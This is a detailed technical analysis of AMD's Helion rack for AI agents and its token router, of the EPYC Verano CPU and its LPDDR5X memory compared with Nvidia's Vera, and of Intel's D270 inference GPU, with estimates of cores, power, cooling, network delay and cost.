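The rack may still have more CPU cores than its own GPUs can keep busy. If each of the 16 cards served 20 agents, as in the earlier estimate, the rack would run 320 agents. For coding tasks, those agents would need about 180 cores, fewer than one Venice chip has. With heavy tool use, they would need about 710 cores, or three chips. Even if the cards served twice as many agents, six chips would be enough. Having more than six makes sense if the CPUs also do other work, or if many of the agents use models outside the rack.

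### The token router

Helion's token router sends each agent's model calls to either a frontier model or an open model. Frontier models are among the most capable and are usually available only through their developers' cloud services, while open models can be downloaded and run on a company's own GPUs. The name "token router" probably comes from the way cloud services charge customers for each token a model reads or writes.

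Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent is working through a 30-page contract and asks a model on what date the contract ends. The request might pass through the router like this:

1. The agent, on a CPU node, sends the router the question and the text of the contract, about 20,000 tokens.
2. The router classifies the request as simple, since the answer is in the text. It also checks the company's rules and finds that contracts with this supplier must not leave the building.
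3. It forwards the request to an open model on one of the MI350P cards.
4. The model returns the date, and the router passes it back to the agent, which enters it in a database.

If the agent instead asked whether the contract conflicted with three others, the router might choose a frontier model, provided the rules allowed it. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, reading the contract once in the cloud would cost only 10 cents, but an agent may send the same text dozens of times while it works.

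This example shows only how such a router can work, because AMD has disclosed little about its own beyond its purpose. Thomas describes it as a way to use frontier models in the cloud alongside open models in the rack. 李 (2026), in *最高支持3.2万个CPU核心！AMD推出Helion智能体AI机架，兼顾纯CPU与GPU混合配置*, adds that it distributes the calls automatically and works with different inference back ends, the programs that run the models. These descriptions don't explain how the router judges a request, who sets its rules or what happens when it chooses a model that is too weak.

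AMD has worked on similar software before. The vLLM project, which develops a widely used open-source program for running models, announced that it was working with AMD to bring its Semantic Router to AMD's GPUs (vLLM, 2025). Semantic Router chooses among several models for each request. It would be an obvious basis for Helion's router, but AMD has not publicly connected the two.

Michael Nordquist, who heads product marketing for AMD's computing and graphics group, has argued for combining frontier models with local ones, which run on a company's own hardware. ITPro's *AMD hops on the agentic bandwagon at Advancing AI 2026* (2026) quotes his view that local models work well for some tasks and that customers will want frontier models for others. AMD profits when customers buy hardware for local models. Whether the customers save money depends on how heavily they use the hardware, because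 a card costs the same to buy whether it is busy or idle.

Changing models in the middle of a task adds cost because each model keeps a separate cache, so the new model has to process the entire conversation before it can answer. For an agent with a long history, this can cancel the saving from using a cheaper model for one step. A router can avoid this by choosing one model for the whole task, but then many simple steps may run at frontier prices.

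### How Helion differs from Helios

Helios, which AMD first showed at the 2025 OCP summit and launched in July 2026, is a rack for training and running large models. It combines 72 MI455X GPUs with 18 EPYC Venice CPUs, according to TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy*, and a fast internal network lets the GPUs work together on one model. Helion is for running agents and their tools, and has at most 16 GPUs and sometimes none. Helios also needs the Open Rack Wide, a cabinet that Meta designed and submitted to OCP. It measures 48 inches across the outside, about twice the width of Helion's cabinet. Killian notes that customers can use either rack alone or both together, with Helion running the agents and Helios running the models. Both racks are blueprints. AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* describes Helios as "a reference design, not a product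 for sale".

| | Helion, CPU-only | Helion, all-in-one | Helios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Running agents for hyperscale operators | Running agents and models for enterprises | Training and running large models |
| CPUs | Up to 128 EPYC Venice | Depends on the configuration | 18 EPYC Venice |
| GPUs | None | Up to 16 MI350P | 72 MI455X |
| GPU memory | None | Up to 2.3 terabytes | 31 terabytes |
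| Cabinet | Open Rack v3 | Open Rack v3 | Open Rack Wide |

Helios has more than 13 times as much GPU memory as the all-in-one Helion. An enterprise that wants to run the largest open models for many users would need Helios, a similar system, or rented computing power.

How many Helios racks one CPU-only Helion can support depends on the agents' tools and on how many agents each GPU serves. The earlier estimate of 20 agents per GPU was based on an Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes, so if the number of agents grew in proportion to memory, each GPU would serve 108. The table shows results for both 20 and 108 agents per GPU, with the same tool and model times as before.

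| Kind of work | Helios racks per Helion, 20 agents per GPU | Helios racks per Helion, 108 agents per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Light tools, such as reading files | 285 | 53 |
| Coding | 41 | 7.6 |
| Heavy tools, such as simulations | 10 | 1.9 |

These numbers don't include the CPUs inside Helios. With 256 cores each, its 18 CPUs would have 4,608 cores in total, more than the coding agents need even at 108 agents per GPU. But those CPUs also have to prepare data for the GPUs and manage requests, and an operator may not want agents to run untrusted code on the same machines. The separate rack is most useful if the agents' tools need a lot of computing power, if the containers reserve far more resources than they use, or if the operator wants to keep agents off the model servers.

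The industry may be planning for such conditions. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Thomas that the industry expects to go from 16 GPUs or other AI chips per CPU to four, and eventually to one. Helios already has four GPUs per CPU. To reach one GPU per CPU, an operator would have to add a full CPU-only Helion rack for every 2.4 Helios racks. That is close to the estimate for heavy tools and 108 agents per GPU, and about three times as many Helion racks as the table suggests for coding agents.

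### Partners

*AMD推出Helion智能体AI机架设计，最高支持32768核，思科戴尔等八厂商联合背书* (龙, 2026) reports that eight companies said they would support Helion: Cisco, Dell, Hon Hai (the parent company of Foxconn), HPE, Lenovo, QCT, Supermicro and Wiwynn. TBR lists HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and Wiwynn among the companies that offer or manufacture Helios.

Some partners committed to more than others. Supermicro said it would bring Helion to market through its existing modular data center products. Dell described combining Helion with PowerRack, its own rack system, and HPE mentioned networking options for both air and liquid cooling. Cisco spoke more generally of connecting, managing and securing the systems.

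The choice of manufacturer will matter more than it would for a finished AMD product, because Helion racks can differ in their CPUs, amount of memory, cooling and whether they have GPUs. AMD and its partners planned to make the first configurations available in November 2026.

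## How ready is Helion, and what do analysts doubt?

AMD planned to make the first Helion racks available in November 2026, but as of early December neither AMD nor its partners appear to have confirmed a delivery. According to one news report, which doesn't name the models, more than 10 have been certified. Analysts think that running agents and models on separate racks could keep GPUs busier, but they warn that the resulting network traffic may complicate deployment and offset some of the savings.

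### Availability

According to AMD's announcement, as Gibson reproduces it, manufacturers were still developing their Helion configurations in October. On the day of the announcement, Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that the design would ship in 2027. AMD's November date and the 2027 date could both be right, since a manufacturer can start taking orders months before it delivers. Tom's Hardware may also be wrong about the date, as it probably is about the version of the cabinet. ServerNews and 龙 also give the November date, but they rely on AMD's announcement and so don't confirm it independently.

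A few weeks between announcement and availability is short for a new rack. AMD first showed Helios in October 2025 and planned the first shipments for the end of September 2026, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. About a month later, AMD reported the first revenue from those shipments on its earnings call (Hsiao, 2026, *AMD expands server CPU ambitions*).

Helion needs less new engineering because its cabinet follows an existing standard, its GPUs plug into ordinary expansion slots, and it does not need a special network to make 72 GPUs work as one. The newest major part is the EPYC Venice CPU, which was already in production in July. AMD expected the large server makers and cloud companies to introduce Venice systems in the last quarter of the year.

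The supply of CPUs may delay Helion more than its design does. A full rack uses 128 Venice chips, as many as seven Helios racks use, and CPU makers can now sell everything they produce. A manufacturer could therefore have a finished Helion model but only a few racks to sell. It could also put the same chips into ordinary servers, which its customers already know how to install.

EconoTimes reported on 12 November that the Helion range included more than 10 certified models. The article does not identify the models, their manufacturers, who certified them or its source. AMD or the manufacturers probably did the certification themselves, since OCP does not seem to have published a Helion specification to check a rack against. Certification would be a sign of progress because it suggests that someone has assembled and tested these combinations of parts, but it does not show that customers have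 received any.

Buyers have to order Helion from a manufacturer, and none of the eight companies that endorsed it appears to have published a configuration, price and delivery date for a specific model.

Delivery dates may also vary by manufacturer. AMD was earning revenue from Helios in early November, but HPE had not launched its version as of 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking*. The two names are easy to confuse, but readers can learn little about Helion from news that Helios is shipping.

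AMD also does not appear to have contributed the Helion specification to OCP yet, although it intends the design to be open. Even if AMD submitted the specification promptly, OCP would still have to approve it. Until OCP publishes it, manufacturers that aren't AMD partners have no public specification to build from.

| | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EPYC Venice CPU | In production since at least July |
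| Helios rack | First revenue shipments by early November |
| Helion rack | Planned for November, no confirmed delivery |
| Certified Helion models | More than 10, according to one report that names no source |
| Helion specification at OCP | Planned, no sign of a submission |

### Power and cooling

Udinmwen pointed out that AMD's October presentation gave no figures for power or cooling. He suggested that the rack could be too much for traditional data centers. EconoTimes' November article gave the first figures, putting the CPU-only racks at about 120 kilowatts with liquid cooling and 60 kilowatts with air cooling. These figures are not in AMD's announcement, and no manufacturer seems to have published them.

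The figures are plausible. Dividing 120 kilowatts among 128 CPUs gives about 940 watts per chip, which also has to cover memory, storage, network connections and power supply losses. At that rate, 60 kilowatts is enough for 64 chips, or 16,384 cores. The air-cooled version therefore probably holds about half of the full 32,768 cores, and a customer who wants all of them will almost certainly need liquid cooling.

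The table shows estimates of what each version would require of a building, compared with a 10-kilowatt rack, which is already a fairly high load for an ordinary company server room. The estimates assume that air warms by 15 degrees Celsius and water by 10 degrees as they pass through the rack, and that in the liquid-cooled rack, water removes 80 percent of the heat and air the rest.

| | Ordinary rack, 10 kW | Air-cooled Helion, 60 kW | Liquid-cooled Helion, 120 kW |
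|---|---|---|---|
| Current per phase, 400-volt three-phase supply | 14 A | 87 A | 173 A |
| Air through the rack per second | 0.6 m³ | 3.3 m³ | 1.3 m³ |
| Water through the rack per second | None | None | 2.3 litres |
| Electricity per year at full load | 88 MWh | 526 MWh | 1,051 MWh |

An air-cooled Helion would use as much power and cooling as six ordinary racks. In a 50-square-metre room with a three-metre ceiling, all the air would have to pass through the rack every 45 seconds. If the air conditioning failed while the rack kept running on batteries, the air would warm by about 20 degrees in the first minute, or somewhat less because walls and equipment absorb some heat. The cooling system therefore needs backup power too, which many small server rooms don't provide.

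Liquid cooling moves most of the heat into water, but the room still needs air conditioning. Under these assumptions, the 120-kilowatt rack releases 24 kilowatts into the room, more than twice as much as the ordinary rack.

These loads seem to conflict with AMD's promise that customers can deploy Helion in their existing infrastructure. The promise is more realistic for a partly filled rack. With 10 kilowatts, a company could run 10 Venice chips, which have 2,560 cores in total. At the earlier estimate of 0.56 cores per agent, that is enough for about 4,600 coding agents, and few companies run that many at once.

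The all-in-one rack may also be easier to accommodate. Its 16 GPU cards draw up to 9.6 kilowatts, and six CPUs would add about 5.6. That makes about 15 kilowatts, not counting fans, network switches and general-purpose servers. AMD does not seem to have published a total for this version.

According to the research firm ABI Research, AMD and the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric validated a data center design for 246-kilowatt Helios racks, in clusters of up to 10.4 megawatts. The design's documentation covers power distribution, cooling and floor layouts. Helion appears to have no equivalent, so each customer has to work out these details with the manufacturer and the building's engineers.

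### Separating agents from models

Analysts who spoke to Thomas said that running agents on the CPU-only Helion and models on separate GPU racks could make better use of GPUs. A server with both CPUs and GPUs has a fixed ratio of the two, so its GPUs may run short of requests when agents have to wait for CPUs. An operator with separate racks can add CPUs without adding GPUs and let agents on several CPU racks share the same GPUs.

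Kanishka Chauhan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Thomas that AMD's approach reflects how companies already divide the work, with CPUs managing much of what happens around the model. This makes Helion less technically risky, since agents already call models over networks, as they did in Choi and colleagues' tests. It also means that a company can separate the CPU work from the model without Helion, by putting ordinary CPU servers next to its GPU racks.

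#### How much delay does the network add?

The analysts' worry is that the network demands could complicate deployment and erode the savings. A small calculation gives a sense of the scale for a coding agent, with these assumptions:

- Each step takes 15 seconds, of which the model uses 10 and the tool 5.
- The conversation has grown to 100,000 tokens, or about 0.5 megabytes of text, and the agent program sends all of it to the model at every step.
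- The model's reply is short enough to ignore.

| Location of the model | Speed of the connection | Time to send the text | Round trip | Delay per step | Share of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data center | 25 Gb/s | 0.16 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 0.004% |
| Another data center, 1,000 km away | 1 Gb/s | 4 ms | 15 ms | 19 ms | 0.13% |
| Cloud service, called from an office | 100 Mb/s | 40 ms | 50 ms | 90 ms | 0.6% |

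Even in the slowest case, the network adds less than one percent to the step time. The delay would matter more for an agent that makes many short model calls. If a step took one second instead of 15, the distant data center would add about 2 percent.

The total traffic is also small. If the 59,000 coding agents that could fit on a full Helion each sent 0.5 megabytes every 15 seconds, the rack would send about 16 gigabits per second, or 2% of what a single 800-gigabit connection could carry. Copying container files to the rack, at the earlier estimate of 3.4 terabits per second, would produce about 200 times as much traffic as the agents send, whether or not the models run in the same rack.

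#### Where the network could become a problem

Some agents operate a web browser by looking at screenshots. An agent that resent 50 one-megabyte screenshots at every step would send 100 times as much data as the coding agent. The delay within a data center would still be only about 17 milliseconds, but an office with a 100-megabit connection would need four seconds to send them. With 59,000 such agents, the rack would send about 1.6 terabits per second. A model service can avoid most of this traffic by storing each image the first time it arrives.

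The key-value cache is even larger, at about 625 megabytes per agent request in Park and colleagues' measurements. Some operators may want to free GPU memory by moving an agent's cache elsewhere while a tool runs. Moving it to memory in the Helion rack and back at every step would take 0.2 seconds each way over a 25-gigabit connection. For 59,000 agents, this would create about 20 terabits per second of traffic in each direction, a fifth of the bandwidth AMD lists for Helion. Keeping the caches in or near the GPU rack would make more sense, because only text would then cross the network.

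That arrangement creates a scheduling problem. When a tool finishes, the agent's next request has to reach the GPUs that hold its cache, because any others would have to process the whole conversation again. At an assumed 20,000 tokens per second, reprocessing 100,000 tokens takes five seconds, several thousand times the network delay within a data center. The software that distributes requests therefore affects performance far more than the distance between racks does.

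The analysts' warning about complexity is better founded than a general worry about bandwidth, at least for agents that work with text. An operator with separate racks has to coordinate two systems, keep each agent matched to its cache, and plan for failures of the link between the racks. The operator also has to secure that link, because the containers may run untrusted code and need access to the model servers.

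#### What the savings could be worth

How much separating the CPUs from the GPUs saves depends mostly on how long the GPUs would otherwise have waited. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, puts the cost of a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. If separate CPUs let its GPUs do 10 percent more work, the gain would be worth about $525,000 of hardware per rack. That is about $4 million per Helion, using the earlier estimate for coding of 7.6 Helios racks for each Helion.

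In this example, the operator comes out ahead if the Helion rack, its share of the network and the extra administration cost less than $4 million. The 10 percent figure is only an illustration. GPUs that already have enough requests from other agents would gain nothing, and Helios has its own CPUs, which may be able to run some of the tools. A fair calculation would also subtract the cost of any ordinary servers the Helion rack replaces.

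#### AMD's answer

AMD does not seem to have responded to the analysts directly, but its all-in-one rack avoids part of the problem. The agents and their models share one rack, so requests to local models don't cross the building's network, and the manufacturer can test the whole system before delivery. That should make the system simpler to install, but it will hardly make agents faster, since the delay between racks in the same data center is under a millisecond.

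The all-in-one rack also loses some of the benefit of keeping CPUs and GPUs separate. The customer again has to choose the ratio of the two in advance, and if its agents later need more of either, it has to change the rack's contents or connect the rack to other machines. Requests that the token router sends to frontier models still leave the building.

More broadly, AMD says partners can adjust the mix of processors to each customer's needs. A company could start with an all-in-one rack and add separate CPU racks once it has measured what its agents do. It would need performance and price figures for both versions to choose well.

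### Prices, benchmarks and customers

Neither AMD nor the manufacturers appear to have published a price for Helion. The reported price of Helios is a poor guide because GPUs and their memory probably account for most of it, and the larger Helion has no GPUs. Helion's price will depend heavily on what manufacturers pay for CPUs and memory. In a full rack of 128 CPUs, each additional $1,000 per chip adds $128,000.

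Helion also seems to have no independent benchmarks. Thomas notes that the listed bandwidth of 102 terabits per second is planned, and that AMD has not demonstrated it in a customer's data center. AMD's claims about agents per watt and per dollar concern the Venice chip, but the rack's power supplies, cooling and network also affect both figures.

The most useful test would compare a Helion rack with ordinary servers using the same Venice chips. Both would run the same agents, with the same memory reserved per container and the same limit on response time. The difference in agents per kilowatt and per dollar would show what the rack design contributes. A comparison with older CPUs would mostly measure the improvement in the chips.

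AMD has not named a customer for Helion either. The eight companies that endorsed it are suppliers that hope to sell the racks or equipment for them. According to 龙, Dell's Arun Narayanan called Helion combined with Dell's PowerRack a complete and validated way to deploy computing for agents, but Dell wants to sell that product. Nvidia, by contrast, could name four cloud companies that were already running its Vera Rubin racks in July.

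## What is new about AMD's EPYC Verano CPU?

EPYC Verano, or EPYC 9006 LP, is AMD's first server CPU with an interface for LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones and laptops. AMD designed it mainly to work beside GPUs in its next generation of AI racks. The company plans to release it in the second half of 2027 with up to 72 fast cores or 192 compact ones. Verano's memory saves power, but it has half the maximum bandwidth of the memory in EPYC Venice, AMD's current server CPU.

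Lisa Su held up a Verano chip in the summit keynote on 12 October. AMD had already announced the chip, but this was the first time it had shown a physical one, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD 차세대 서버 CPU에 LPDDR5X…저전력 D램 수요 확대*.

### The job of a host CPU

In July, AMD (2026) divided data center CPUs into those that run agents and their tools, those that run ordinary business software such as databases, and those that keep GPUs supplied with work. AMD calls a server that does the last job an AI host node. Venice comes in versions for all three jobs, while AMD built Verano for the host node.

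A host CPU first prepares data. For inference, it splits incoming text into tokens. For training, it reads files from storage, decompresses them and groups the examples into batches. It then copies the result to the GPU's memory.

The host also schedules the GPU's work. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs, and software on the CPU starts them and decides which users' requests to process together. If each step of text generation takes 20 milliseconds on the GPU, and the CPU then needs 1 millisecond to set up the next, the GPU is idle almost 5 percent of the time. Software can hide much of this delay by setting up steps in advance. The remaining delay depends largely on the speed of individual cores, which is why host CPUs often have fewer but faster ones.

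CPU memory can also hold data that does not fit in GPU memory, such as the key-value caches of agents waiting for their tools. At 625 megabytes per request, as Park and colleagues measured, one terabyte holds 1,600 caches. When AMD described Verano in July, it mentioned only feeding GPUs, but operators could also use its memory for caches. CPU memory is far too slow to replace HBM, since the MI455X GPU in Helios reads its own memory about 28 times as fast, but it is fast enough for caches that sit unused for several seconds at a time.

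### Cores, socket and release date

Reports about Verano have contradicted each other since July. AMD's November presentation settles most of the differences.

| | Reports in July | Reports in October | AMD in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 72 | 72 or up to 192 | Up to 72 Zen 6 or 192 Zen 6c |
| Highest clock speed | 5 GHz | 5 GHz | 5.3 GHz (Zen 6) or 4.1 GHz (Zen 6c) |
| Socket or platform | SP8 | SP8 or SB1 | SB1 |
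| Release | Second half of 2027 | 2027 | Second half of 2027 |

The two core counts belong to different versions of the chip. AMD assembles its server CPUs from chiplets, separate pieces of silicon in one package. According to TecStudio's *AMD EPYC Verano terá até 192 núcleos e memória LPDDR5X para servidores* (2026), Verano has up to six active compute chiplets. Each carries either 12 standard Zen 6 cores or 32 of the more compact Zen 6c cores, which run at lower clock speeds:

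6 × 12 = 72 cores

6 × 32 = 192 cores

Two more chiplets in the package are inactive. With eight active ones, Verano would have the same maximums as Venice, 96 and 256 cores.

AMD also reported that Zen 6 completes up to 27 percent more instructions per clock cycle, but the slides TecStudio describes do not specify the baseline. ServerNews' *Процессоры EPYC Verano 9006 LP для суперчипов AMD выйдут в следующем году* (2026) reports that Verano and Venice complete the same number of instructions per cycle, so the 27 percent is probably a gain over the previous generation, Turin.

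Sources also disagreed about Verano's socket, which connects the CPU to its circuit board. In July, Tom's Hardware and Mujtaba's *AMD EPYC Verano "Highest Frequency" & Venice-X "3D V-Cache" CPUs Launch* (2026) reported that Verano would use SP8, the smaller of Venice's two sockets. But xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026) reported that Verano would have its own package.

AMD's November presentation names a new socket, SB1, as Verano's platform and allows up to 500 watts for computing, so customers should not expect Verano to fit into a Venice circuit board. The cooler manufacturer Dynatron had listed a cooler for SB1 in early October, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *AMD Verano* (2026), but *AMD prezentuje procesory EPYC Verano dla AI* (Wedelek, 2026) still named SP8 a week later. Dynatron's cooler has a fan, and its name, SB1-4U-ACTIVE, suggests a server four units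 high, so some manufacturers may also sell Verano in air-cooled servers.

Verano's release date has changed less. In its November presentation, AMD listed it for the second half of 2027. AMD plans to ship the SP8 versions of Venice in the first half of that year, so anyone who assumes that Verano uses SP8 could expect it too early.

AMD does not appear to have published prices, individual models or a more exact date. It is also unclear which systems will use each version. ServerNews and TecStudio report that the November presentation lists Helion as a compatible host system, although AMD introduced Helion with Venice. AMD may plan a later Helion with Verano, or "Helion" may be a mistake for "Helios" in the presentation.

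### How LPDDR5X changes the server

Most servers use DDR5 memory on RDIMMs, long circuit boards that stand upright in slots beside the CPU. A faster variant, the MRDIMM, reads from two groups of memory chips in turn. LPDDR5X memory runs at a lower voltage, but manufacturers traditionally soldered it to the main circuit board, so a data center could not add memory or replace a faulty part without replacing the board.

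SOCAMM2 removes that drawback. It is a small, replaceable module that carries LPDDR5X chips and lies flat on the circuit board. According to AMD's *A Look Ahead* (2026), JEDEC, the memory standards body, approved the format, and Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have announced or demonstrated modules. Buyers may therefore be able to choose between suppliers.

#### Bandwidth

AMD lists 24 memory channels, each making up to 8,533 million transfers per second, and a total bandwidth of 0.8 terabytes per second. The figures fit together if each channel moves 4 bytes per transfer:

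8,533 million × 4 bytes = 34.1 gigabytes per second per channel

34.1 × 24 channels = 819 gigabytes per second

The channel width is inferred from AMD's total bandwidth. A width of 2 bytes per transfer would give 410 gigabytes per second and 8 bytes would give 1,638, neither of which matches AMD's figure.

Venice has only 16 memory channels, but each is twice as wide as Verano's, and its total bandwidth is higher. With MRDIMMs, which make 12,800 million transfers per second, Venice reaches 1,638 gigabytes per second, exactly twice Verano's bandwidth at these widths. With standard DDR5 at 8,000 million transfers per second, it still reaches 1,024 gigabytes per second.

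#### Power

AMD estimates that LPDDR5X uses 30 to 40 percent less power than DDR5 modules of similar bandwidth, according to ServerNews.

A rack with 18 CPUs, like today's Helios, would save 540 to 720 watts. That is less than 0.3 percent of the 246 kilowatts in the Helios data center design, because GPUs use most of the power. The same saving per CPU would matter more in a rack without GPUs. For a Helion with 128 CPUs, it would total about 4 to 5 kilowatts, or 3 to 4 percent of the rack's estimated 120 kilowatts.

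Because the modules lie flat, air also flows over them more easily, and a liquid-cooled server can use simpler metal plates to draw off their heat.

#### Capacity

A Verano CPU can have up to 1.5 terabytes of memory. Micron already ships 256-gigabyte SOCAMM2 modules, as Mujtaba notes, and six of them would provide that amount. Venice can hold more, and would have 4 terabytes with a 256-gigabyte module on each of its 16 channels.

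The 1.5 terabytes of memory is probably enough for a host CPU, but it could limit the 192-core version if customers run agents on it. *Beyond Energy* describes a test with 12 gigabytes and 1.5 logical cores per container. At that ratio, the 192-core version would have enough cores for 256 containers but enough memory for only 128. The 72-core version would run out of cores first, at 96 containers.

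#### Errors and repair

SOCAMM2 is easier to repair than soldered memory but handles errors less well than RDIMMs. In a server that runs around the clock, memory chips occasionally return a wrong bit or fail altogether. Unlike phone memory, which did not need such protection, RDIMMs have extra circuits that correct many of these errors, and some RDIMMs can keep working after part of the module fails.

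AMD warned in April that this weakness may at first limit LPDDR5X modules to certain uses, mainly those where software can recover from hardware failures. Memory makers are adding chips and software to address it. AMD expects RDIMMs to remain standard in general-purpose servers for years, partly because they are more robust and cost less.

AI training fits the description fairly well, since the software regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last copy. But a host that crashes still takes its GPUs out of service and can interrupt a job running on thousands of others. A crash usually disrupts inference less, because another server can take over the requests, although it may have to rebuild their caches.

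### The link to Instinct MI500

Verano will be the host CPU for Helios 500, the successor to the current Helios, according to xpu.pub. Helios 500 will use GPUs from the Instinct MI500 series, which AMD (2026) has on its roadmap for 2027, with a newer version of HBM and both copper and optical connections.

The CPU and GPUs will communicate over xGMI, AMD's own type of link. A link consists of parallel lanes, and each xGMI lane on Verano can carry up to 112 gigabits per second. The same chip also supports PCIe 6.0, the usual standard for connecting GPUs and other cards, at 64 gigabits per second per lane. AMD does not seem to have stated how many lanes each GPU will get. With 16, a common number for GPUs, the bandwidth in each direction before overhead would be:

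xGMI: 16 × 112 ÷ 8 = 224 gigabytes per second

PCIe 6.0: 16 × 64 ÷ 8 = 128 gigabytes per second

Moving a 625-megabyte cache from CPU memory to a GPU would take 2.8 milliseconds at the xGMI speed, compared with the earlier estimate of 200 milliseconds from a separate Helion rack.

If several GPUs shared the link, memory bandwidth would also become a limit. Four GPUs with 16 lanes each could together request 896 gigabytes per second, slightly more than Verano's memory can deliver. A faster link would then bring little benefit without faster memory.

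Four GPUs per CPU is a plausible ratio because Helios already has it, as did a planned system in an early leak, which combined 64 Verano CPUs with 256 MI500 GPUs across three connected racks. Tom's Hardware's *AMD preps Mega Pod with 256 Instinct MI500 AI GPUs, Verano CPUs* attributes the leak to the research firm SemiAnalysis and cautions that the details could change. AMD has since used the name Helios for its racks, and the final Helios 500 may differ in size.

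Verano's sales will depend heavily on the MI500. If the GPU is late, the CPU loses its main use until the GPU arrives. AMD also plans to release its next CPU generation, Florence, in 2028, with a separate design for host nodes, so a long MI500 delay could leave Verano little time on the market.

### Verano and Nvidia's Vera

Nvidia's Vera is the closest existing equivalent to Verano. Both CPUs use LPDDR5X on SOCAMM2 modules, and each has a fast private link to its maker's GPUs. The table compares their published specifications and the bandwidth per core calculated from them.

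| | Verano, 72 cores | Verano, 192 cores | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 144 | 384 | 176 |
| Instruction set | x86 | x86 | Arm |
| Memory transfers per second, per data line | 8,533 million | 8,533 million | 9,600 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.8 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per core | 11.4 GB/s | 4.3 GB/s | 13.6 GB/s |
| Maximum memory | 1.5 TB | 1.5 TB | 1.5 TB |
| Power | Up to 500 W | Up to 500 W | 450 W |
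| Status | Second half of 2027 | Second half of 2027 | In customers' systems |

The power figures for Verano and Vera may not cover the same components. Verano's figure is AMD's limit for the SB1 platform, while Vera's is Nvidia's rating for the chip, as AMD cites it.

Vera has 50 percent more bandwidth than Verano because its memory is 12.5 percent faster and it appears, from its total bandwidth, to have 1,024 data lines, a third more than Verano's 768. Faster modules alone would therefore not close the gap for Verano.

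The difference grows when measured per GPU. Nvidia combines one Vera with two Rubin GPUs in what it calls a superchip, according to Tom's Hardware, so each GPU has 0.6 terabytes per second of CPU memory bandwidth and 750 gigabytes of CPU memory. If one Verano serves four MI500 GPUs, each gets 0.2 terabytes per second and 375 gigabytes. An operator who keeps many caches in CPU memory would have more capacity and bandwidth for them per GPU with Nvidia's arrangement.

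A 72-core Verano would provide 18 CPU cores per GPU, and a 192-core version would provide 48. Vera provides 44 per Rubin GPU, which may be one reason for AMD to offer the larger chip. This comparison is only a rough guide, because an MI500 and a Rubin GPU may need different amounts of CPU work.

Verano's individual cores could be faster than Vera's. AMD estimates that a 96-core Venice has up to 1.2 times the single-core performance of Vera, and Verano uses the same type of core as Venice. But the estimate comes from a general-purpose benchmark, which does not measure how well a CPU keeps GPUs busy.

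There appear to be no independent test results for Verano. Phoronix, an independent Linux testing site, found Vera 10 percent faster on average than AMD's high-frequency EPYC 9575F, according to NVIDIA's blog. The 9575F belongs to the Turin generation, so the result is little help in judging Verano's performance.

Verano uses the x86 instruction set, so it can run programs compiled for Intel and AMD processors. Many programs also exist in Arm versions, but a company with old or specialized software may have to recompile or replace it for Vera. This matters most when customers run their own tools on the CPU. It matters less on a host node, where the chip maker and the main AI software projects supply much of the software.

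Nvidia also sells Vera without GPUs, for servers that run agents and other CPU work. AMD offers Venice for that work and has promoted Verano mainly as part of a GPU system. So customers who want a CPU-only rack with LPDDR5X can already buy one from Nvidia, while AMD has not clearly committed to offering one. For GPU systems, Verano will arrive at least a year after cloud companies began running Vera beside Rubin GPUs.

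## What did Intel reveal about its data center GPU?

The Intel GPU D-series, formerly code-named Crescent Island, is a line of inference GPUs that fit into ordinary air-cooled servers. At the summit, Intel disclosed a memory bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes per second and a peak FP8 speed of 1.3 petaflops. The cards have up to 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X memory, which can hold very large models, but the bandwidth limits how fast those models generate output. Customers had engineering samples in October, and the cards will probably go on sale in 2027.

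### The D270 and its two memory sizes

Intel announced the Crescent Island GPU at the 2025 OCP summit with 160 gigabytes of memory, and by June 2026 it had raised the maximum to 480 gigabytes. In August, Intel described the chip's architecture at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. TechRadar's *Diamonds, Crescents and Wildcats* (2026) noted that Intel had still not published the chip's memory bandwidth, which largely determines the cost of each token.

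Killian (2026) reports in *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast* that the first product is the D270. The card is two slots wide, draws up to 350 watts and plugs into a standard PCIe 5.0 slot. A server can hold up to eight. Intel's own version has 160 gigabytes of memory, and only partners will build cards with up to 480. Martin describes the D-series simply as a 480-gigabyte GPU, so a buyer could expect three times as much memory as Intel's card has.

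The difference matters for Intel's claims that one card supports models with up to 300 billion parameters and that eight cards support more than a trillion. In FP8, 300 billion parameters take up 300 gigabytes, which requires a partner's card. Intel's own card could hold such a model only in FP4, where it takes up 150 gigabytes and leaves 10 for everything else. The trillion-parameter claim is easier to meet because eight of Intel's own cards have 1.28 terabytes in total. No partner appears to have announced a 480-gigabyte card with a price and a date.

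Intel is sending engineering samples to server manufacturers, cloud providers and software developers, according to ServerNews' *Анонсирован Intel GPU D270, оптимизированный для инференса агентного ИИ* (2026). TechSpot reported in June that Intel planned to send samples in the second half of 2026 and that availability was likely in 2027. The samples are on schedule, but Intel does not seem to have published a launch date or price.

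Martin lists the partners as server makers Asus, Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro; storage company NetApp; and software companies Nutanix, Red Hat and VMware. Intel says it is working with them to bring the GPU into production, but that does not commit any of them to selling it.

### Inside the chip

The D270 has 32 Xe cores, which are much larger than CPU cores. Each has eight vector engines for general arithmetic and eight matrix engines for the multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. HotHardware's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores, 480GB LPDDR5X* points out that Intel's Arc Pro B70, a workstation card that starts at $949, has the same numbers of cores and engines. The two chips differ mainly in what each engine can do.

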